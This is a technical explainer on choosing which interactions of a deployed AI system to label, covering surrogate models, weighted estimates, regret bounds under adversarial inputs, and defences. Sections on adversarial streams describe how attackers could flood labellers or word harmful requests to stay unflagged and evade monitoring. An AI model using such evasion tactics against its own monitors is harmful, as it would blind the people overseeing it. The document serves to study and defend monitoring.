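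The expected loss should come from a second model, called a surrogate. If the developer estimates the loss from the tested model's own predictions, the inputs on which that model is confidently wrong will have almost no chance of selection. A surrogate's predictions can differ from the tested model's, and the developer can retrain the surrogate after each new test label. Kossen and colleagues found that an ensemble of models similar to the tested one worked reliably as a surrogate.

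Testing and training require labels on different questions. A good query rule for training avoids questions on which experts split evenly. A test has to include them, because the model will often get them wrong and those errors count towards its loss. BALD removes aleatoric uncertainty from its score, so it is a poor method for choosing which test questions to label.

### Combining labels with predictions

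A developer can also use a model's predictions for the interactions that nobody labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate an average label by

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right),$$

where $f(X_i)$ is the prediction for interaction $i$, $Y_i$ is its label, $\pi(X_i)$ is its query probability and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the developer buys the label. The estimate starts from the average prediction and uses the labels to correct it. If the model predicts "no failure" for an interaction with a query probability of 0.1% and the label says "failure", the estimated number of failures rises by 1,000. The corrections make the estimate right on average however bad the predictions are.

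Bad predictions still make it less precise. The variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\big(Y - f(X)\big)^2\right],$$

so large errors do the most harm where the query probability is low. Take the AI judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable interactions. In a day's traffic with 1,495 failures, it makes about 10,100 errors. Predicting "no failure" every time would make only 1,495. The table shows how precisely 2,000 labels would measure the number of failures that day.

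| Method | Standard error, in failures |
|---|---|
| Random labels, no predictions | 865 |
| Random labels, judge's yes-or-no verdicts | 2,250 |
| Random labels, calibrated probabilities | 815 |
| Selected labels, calibrated probabilities | 350 |

Calibrated probabilities replace each verdict with the actual failure rate among interactions that got the same verdict, which is 12% for those the judge flags and 0.015% for the rest. In the last row, about 460 labels go to the flagged interactions and 1,540 to the others. Random selection without predictions would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

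The choice of query probabilities matters as much as the predictions. Kossen and colleagues and Zrnic and Candès both start from sampling in proportion to the expected error. When the error is yes-or-no and the predictions give only its probability, this rule can be no better than random selection. In the running example, flagged interactions fail 200 times as often as unflagged ones, so 1,340 of the 2,000 labels would go to flagged interactions. The other 660 would have to cover all the unflagged traffic, so the standard error would still be 865 failures. The variance is smallest when the query probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. A flagged interaction is then about 14 times as likely to be labeled as an unflagged one, and the standard error falls to about 560 failures.

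In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, Zrnic and Candès's method needed over 80% fewer labels in the best case than random labeling without predictions. Part of that saving came from the predictions, which would also have helped with random labeling. The method's confidence intervals are only valid for large samples, so they don't solve the problem of a labeled sample that contains no unflagged failures. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) extends the method to protect against poor performance.

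### Dividing the budget

The table shows what different ways of dividing 2,000 daily labels would achieve in the running example, where the true failure rate is 0.15%. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Failures found per day | Standard error, one day | Standard error, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 20 | About 1,980 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.016 |
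| 240 | 1,760 | 25 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 180 | 0.157 | 0.029 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 200 | No overall estimate | No overall estimate |

The best division of labels for measurement finds only an eighth as many failures as labelling only flagged interactions. Putting 200 labels on unflagged traffic still finds 90% as many. The daily estimate from this second split is useless because its standard error is larger than the failure rate, but after a month the developer would know the rate to within about 0.06 percentage points either way. This split is a reasonable starting point for a developer who mainly wants to improve the system. A developer who must decide quickly whether a new version is safe to keep should move closer to the division in the table's second row for a few days.

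The monthly figures assume a constant failure rate. If a new fault appears in the last week, a 30-day average will hide most of its effect, so the developer should also look at each unflagged failure as it arrives.

A developer can use the same label for both measurement and training if it measures first. The weighted estimate is unbiased only for a model that hasn't trained on the labels. New labels can therefore measure the current version, which was trained on earlier labels, and then help train the next version. Testing that next version fairly requires another set of labels. To compare several future versions on the same interactions, the developer has to set some labels aside permanently and can't train on the failures among them.

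## What is left of the savings when inputs are chosen adversarially?

The exponential savings described earlier depend on interactions arriving independently from one distribution. Some users have a reason to break that assumption. For example, someone who has found a way past a content filter benefits if the developer never labels an instance of it. They might flood the labellers with harmless interactions, or word the harmful ones so that their scores stay low.

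When anyone can choose the inputs, tomorrow's interactions may have nothing in common with today's, so theorists can't promise a low error rate on future traffic. Instead, they measure the number of labels used and the regret over a stream of $T$ interactions. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule available, counting mistakes on both labelled and unlabelled interactions. If that rule makes 1,000 mistakes in a day and the learner makes 1,500, the regret is 500.

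Collecting more labels usually reduces regret. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (Hanneke and Yang, 2021) explores this trade-off for independent draws. When an adversary chooses the inputs, *Interactive Machine Learning* sets the goal of regret that grows more slowly than the stream and a label count that grows only logarithmically.

An adversary who chooses the requests can sometimes make the total number of expert calls and wrong guesses grow in proportion to the length of the stream. For the assistant that fails on every request longer than some unknown limit, the learner needed about 14 labels in 1,000 interactions when requests were independent. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes an adversary who instead places each request exactly in the middle of the range that could still contain the limit. The learner must either call an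 expert or guess, with a 50% chance of being wrong. Knowing the answer doesn't help with the next request, which falls in the middle of whatever range remains. The adversary achieves this even though it fixes the whole sequence in advance.

The adversary needs infinitely many possible limits. With only 1,024, it would run out of difficult requests after 10. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, prove a similar result for any 1,024 candidate rules, as long as one of them is always right. A learner that follows the majority of the rules not yet ruled out makes at most 10 mistakes on average, whatever the sequence. This guarantee holds even if the learner labels an interaction with only 50% probability when a quarter of the remaining rules disagree with the rest, and 10% when 1 in 1,024 does.

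### When the adversary controls the answers too

Usually no candidate is always right. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, study the harshest version of the problem, in which the adversary decides what the correct answer to each interaction is. The learner has $N$ candidate classifiers and can buy $m$ labels. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give a simple method for it:

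1. The learner picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that candidate's answer. All the weights are equal at first.
2. It requests the label with probability $m/T$, whatever the interaction looks like.
3. If it gets a label, it reduces the weight of every candidate that was wrong. With 10 candidates and 2,000 labels, each mistake costs a candidate about 5% of its weight.

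The expected regret is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

With 10 candidates, 2,000 labels and a million interactions, the bound is 48,000 extra mistakes, or 4.8 percentage points. It holds even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner has done so far. No other method can do much better in the worst case. With two candidates, some sequence always causes a regret of at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt{m}$, or about 3,100 mistakes here.

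The percentage depends on the number of labels, not the length of the stream, so 2,000 labels give the same 4.8 points for a billion interactions as for a million. But the method randomly selects which interactions to label. Castro and colleagues point out that random selection is the best strategy in the worst case, so adversarial inputs remove the advantage of choosing what to label.

The number of labels has to grow in proportion to the number of interactions, $T$, only if the developer wants regret as low as a learner with every label could guarantee, which is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Guaranteeing at most 3,000 extra mistakes in a million interactions would take about 512,000 labels. If the developer only wants the percentage of extra mistakes to fall towards zero eventually, the number of labels needs to grow only slightly faster than logarithmically.

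The worst case for a query rule can arise without an attacker. In the sequence that proves the lower limit, each correct answer is an independent coin flip with a slight bias, and the learner doesn't know which side the bias favours. A bias smaller than about $1/\sqrt{m}$ is hard to detect with $m$ labels, and because all the interactions are alike, no score can pick out better ones to label.

Labels help more if they arrive before the system answers. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves that when a learner can ask for the best action in advance, its regret falls with the inverse square of the number of queries, once there are enough of them. With 10 possible actions and 100,000 queries per million interactions, the bound is roughly 460 mistakes. A budget of 2,000 queries is too small for the bound to apply.

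### Spending less when the stream is easy

A developer doesn't have to give up selection just because the worst case is possible. Castro and colleagues designed a query rule that keeps the regret guarantee of a learner with every label but buys fewer labels when the candidates agree. If $x$ is the weighted share of candidates that predict "failure", the practical version requests a label with probability

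$$\min\!\left(4x(1-x) + \frac{\eta}{3},\; 1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how fast wrong candidates lose weight. An even split always gets a label. A 90–10 split gets one 36% of the time, and a 99–1 split about 4% of the time.

On easy streams, where one candidate makes at least $\Delta$ fewer mistakes per interaction on average than every other, this takes about $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million interactions, that is 4,000 labels if $\Delta$ is 0.5 and 100,000 if it is 0.1. On difficult streams, the number of labels grows in proportion to the traffic. The term $\eta/3$ also sets a minimum labeling rate. With 10 candidates, this minimum is 0.14% of interactions, or about 1,400 labels a day, even if the candidates never disagree. That is most of the budget in the running example.

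*Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) proves a more specific limit for choosing among $k$ existing models. On an adversarial stream, its method needs at most

$$5\sqrt{T\log k} + 2L$$

labels on average, where $L$ is the number of mistakes the best model makes, leaving out those that every model makes. For 10 models and a million interactions, the first term is about 7,600. If the best model makes 1,495 such mistakes, the total is at most about 10,600. If it makes 50,000, the limit is above 107,000 and grows with the stream for as long as the model's error rate stays the same.

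### When the labels are honest

An attacker on a deployed system usually controls the inputs but not the labels experts give them. Several guarantees assume the same split, with an adversary choosing the inputs and a fixed rule with some noise producing the labels. For linear classifiers, the usual assumption is that an input $x$ gets the label "failure" with probability $(1 + \Delta)/2$, where $\Delta = u^\top x$ and $u$ is an unknown vector of weights. At $\Delta = 0$ both labels are equally likely, and at $\Delta = 0.2$ experts label the input a failure 60% of the time. The bounds depend on $T_\varepsilon$, the number of inputs for which $\Delta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero, and the adversary can make that number as large as it likes.

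Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, assume that the adversary fixes all its inputs in advance. Their query rule, called BBQ, computes

$$r_t = x_t^\top A_t^{-1} x_t,$$

where $A_t$ adds up $x x^\top$ over the labelled inputs and the current one, starting from the identity matrix. This is a novelty score, much like VeSSAL's numerator. For an input of length 1 in a direction that already has $k$ labels, it is about $1/(k+2)$. BBQ requests a label when $r_t$ is above $t^{-\kappa}$, where the developer chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, each direction gets about 1,000 labels in a million interactions, so ten unrelated directions get about 10,000.

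The adversary can't push the number of labels beyond the order of $d\,T^\kappa \ln T$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. It can increase the regret, which is at most on the order of

$$\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2/\kappa}} + \frac{d\ln T}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for whichever $\varepsilon$ makes this smallest. A small $\kappa$ saves labels but makes the middle term enormous. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 10,000 for $\kappa = 0.5$ and 100 million for $\kappa = 0.25$. At $\kappa = 1$, the limit on labels exceeds the length of the stream, and the saving is gone. Using all the labels in an opening phase doesn't work either, because the adversary can send uninformative inputs until the phase ends.

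*Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) allows the adversary to react to the learner's earlier decisions. The learner estimates $\Delta$, computes how far off the estimate could be, and requests a label if the sign of $\Delta$ is still in doubt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + d/\varepsilon$, and the number of labels is at most on the order of $T_\varepsilon + d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

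Here the adversary can waste labels. Suppose it sends the same toss-up question a million times. The true $\Delta$ is zero, so its sign is always in doubt, and the rule almost certainly requests a label every time. BBQ with $\kappa = 0.5$ would request only about 1,000, because its decision depends on how familiar the direction is and not on the labels themselves. The wasted labels prevent no mistakes, since neither answer to a toss-up is better than the other. A developer worried about flooding should therefore prefer a rule that limits the labels in each direction, or add that limit to an uncertainty score.

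Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, extend this kind of guarantee beyond linear models. Their learner relies on a regression method whose own regret is $R$. For a finite set of models, $R$ is at most about the logarithm of their number. The number of labels is at most on the order of

$$T_\varepsilon + \frac{R\,E}{\varepsilon^2},$$

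where $E$ is the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one could still come as a surprise, because some model nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs and differs clearly on the new one. When inputs arrive independently, a version of the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger, replaces $E$.

For the assistant with a length limit, the disagreement coefficient is only 2, but the eluder dimension is infinite because there is always another request closer to the limit that could come as a surprise. The adversary in the binary search exploits this. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that no cleverer rule can avoid the problem entirely. For a million interactions, there is a set of only 1,000 models for which any method that collects fewer than 1,000 labels has a regret of at least 1,000 in some case, even if no label is close to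 a toss-up.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | What the adversary controls | Regret | Labels | When the saving vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz | The correct answers, and can react | $T/\sqrt{m}$ | $m$ | Always, compared with random selection |
| Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona | The inputs, fixed in advance | $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + \varepsilon^{-2/\kappa} + d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d\,T^\kappa$ | $\kappa$ is close to 1 |
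| Dekel and colleagues | The inputs, and can react | $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + d/\varepsilon$ | $T_\varepsilon + d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | A fixed share of inputs are toss-ups |
| Sekhari and colleagues | The inputs, and can react | $\varepsilon T_\varepsilon + R/\varepsilon$ | $T_\varepsilon + RE/\varepsilon^2$ | As above, or $E$ grows with the stream |

The randomised $b/(b+|\text{margin}|)$ rule described earlier has no proven limit on the number of labels. An adversary that keeps every margin near zero would make it label nearly everything.

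### Ordinary traffic with some hostile inputs

Real traffic is rarely adversarial throughout. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts its own. The learner may abstain, and an abstention counts against it only on ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary traffic, then for any $\beta > 0$ it can make at most

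$$\frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

mistakes, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and abstain on at most $2T/\beta$ ordinary inputs on average. For a single threshold ($d = 1$), a million interactions and $\beta = 1{,}000$, that is at most 24 mistakes and 2,000 abstentions.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) treats abstaining as equivalent to requesting a label, but its limit on abstentions doesn't include those on inputs the attacker inserted. These abstentions use no labels if the system simply declines to answer. If each one goes to an expert, the attacker can still use up a budget of 2,000 labels.

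### Flooding and avoiding the flagged set

In the running example, 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged interactions are failures. Suppose an attacker adds 90,000 harmless interactions that the score also flags. The flagged set now contains 100,000 interactions, of which the same 1,000 are failures, so labeling 2,000 of them at random finds about 20 failures instead of 200. Finding 200 would now take 20,000 labels.

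Even so, selection finds about seven times as many failures as labeling a random sample of all traffic would. The attacker would have to add about two million harmless interactions to remove that advantage. A rule that always labels the highest-scoring interactions is much easier to defeat. If the attacker's inputs score higher than the real failures, 2,000 of them are enough to use up the whole labeling budget.

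An attacker can avoid being flagged for labeling without sending extra traffic. Suppose one kind of failure makes up 0.01% of a million interactions a day, or 100 cases, and the score never flags it. A random sample of 1,000 interactions a day takes ten days on average to include the first case, by which time about 1,000 have occurred. There is a 37% chance that it takes longer than ten days.

Attackers may also try to get wrong labels attached to the selected interactions, and researchers have published other attacks on active learning.

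### What the defences cost

Of the usual defences, only randomised querying with a minimum probability works against avoidance without prior knowledge of the failure. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that a learner needs randomness to guarantee anything useful in their setting. If an adversary can predict which interactions will be labelled, it can misbehave only on the others. The random choices therefore have to be secret and independent of the content.

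A developer who labels interactions at random needs 10,000 labels on average to find the first case of a failure that makes up 0.01% of traffic, however the labels are spread over time.

| Random labels per day | Average wait for the first case | Wait for a 95% chance of finding it | Flagged failures found with the other labels | The same after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 days | 150 days | 180 a day | 18 a day |
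| 1,000 | 10 days | 30 days | 100 a day | 10 a day |
| 2,000 | 5 days | 15 days | 0 | 0 |

Moving 800 labels a day from the flagged set to the random slice normally means finding 80 fewer flagged failures a day, but only 8 fewer during the flood. A developer who notices that the failure rate in the flagged set has collapsed can therefore enlarge the random slice while repairing the score, and lose few flagged failures by doing so.

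An attacker can still lengthen the wait by adding traffic. If total traffic doubles, the average wait for a slice of 1,000 rises from 10 days to 20. Keeping the query probability fixed brings the average back to 10 days but doubles the number of random labels.

Per-account limits deal with floods that come from a few accounts. Suppose the 90,000 harmless interactions come from 100 accounts, and the 10,000 genuine ones come from 10,000 different people. If the developer considers only one flagged interaction per account each day, 10,100 remain, and 2,000 labels find about 198 failures. The limit needs no extra labels, but it fails if the attacker can create 90,000 accounts. It also hides failures when much of the genuine traffic comes from one business customer, so such customers need higher limits.

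Limits can also apply to each cluster of similar interactions. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe hybrid methods that use clustering to pick the most uncertain cases from different areas of the input space. If the flood falls into 50 clusters and each cluster can get at most two labels a day, the flood uses at most 100 labels a day. An attacker who writes sufficiently varied text can spread the flood over many more clusters. The limit also slows the labelling of a serious new fault whose cases all look alike.

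Removing near-duplicates is the easiest defence against crude floods. If the 90,000 interactions are 90 messages with 1,000 slightly altered copies of each, only 90 remain. But two nearly identical interactions can deserve different labels. Changing one number in a request for a drug dose, for example, can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. An attacker could hide a failure in a group that the developer has already labelled harmless. Labelling a second, randomly chosen member of one group in ten reduces this risk and adds about 10% to the number of labels.

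Repeated labelling protects against wrong labels but requires many more labels. If each labeller is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. But 2,000 labels then cover only 667 interactions, enough to find about 67 failures in the original flagged set, or 7 during the flood. Asking for two more opinions only when the first label is "failure" uses fewer labels. If a tenth of first labels are failures, 2,000 labels cover about 1,670 interactions. This removes false failures but misses real ones that the first labeller marked as fine.

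Extra opinions also help less when labellers share a misunderstanding. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a search for "nhl new york team" that returns the Los Angeles Kings' page. A hockey fan would know this is a bad match, but several people who don't follow hockey could agree that it is a good one. Their method learns from the labels which labellers are experts on which kinds of input, and can ask only those people. For specialised failures, paying those experts is a better use of money than paying a larger panel of non-experts.

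Near-duplicate removal and per-user limits should come first because they use few or no labels. Neither helps against avoidance, so the random slice is still necessary.

### When the model changes its own stream

The stream can also change in response to the learner even when nobody is attacking the system. Users stop asking for things the system does badly and ask for more of what it does well. Text generated by an earlier version of the system comes back as input, or even as a supposedly correct answer.

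*Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) calls the last of these a replay adversary. Some labels are true, others repeat what a past version of the model would have predicted, and the learner can't tell them apart. To learn a threshold, the paper's learner starts by predicting 0 for everything. The first label of 1 must then be true, because no earlier version predicted 1 there. The learner lowers its threshold to that point, then waits for a 1 below it.

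This method learns slowly because it is cautious. With 1,000 possible positions for the threshold, it can make up to about 1,000 mistakes, whereas following the majority of the remaining positions makes at most 10 when all the labels are true. An adaptive adversary can force any learner to make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A developer can mostly avoid this problem by recording which labels came from experts and never treating the system's own output as a label.

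An agent changes its stream more directly, because each action determines the situation it faces next. Sekhari and colleagues study this case too, with an expert who can label any step. They prove that when the expert's labels are noisy, the number of examples needed to learn from recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that requests labels on the situations it reaches avoids this. The number of toss-ups in its label bound also depends only on the situations that the best policy would have reached, so confusing situations that only the learner reaches don't raise the bound. In a simple test of balancing a pole on a cart, their method matched learners that had every step labelled, while using far fewer labels.

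Other guarantees don't assume that the correct answers stay fixed. *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014) compares the learner with a sequence of classifiers that can change at every step, which is a harder standard to meet than the single best classifier.

Retraining also changes the share of failures that are unflagged. If a new version fixes 900 of the 1,000 flagged failures and none of the 495 unflagged ones, the unflagged share rises from a third to more than four-fifths. Labeling 2,000 interactions chosen with the same score then finds only 20 failures, as it did during the flood, but this time because the system has improved.
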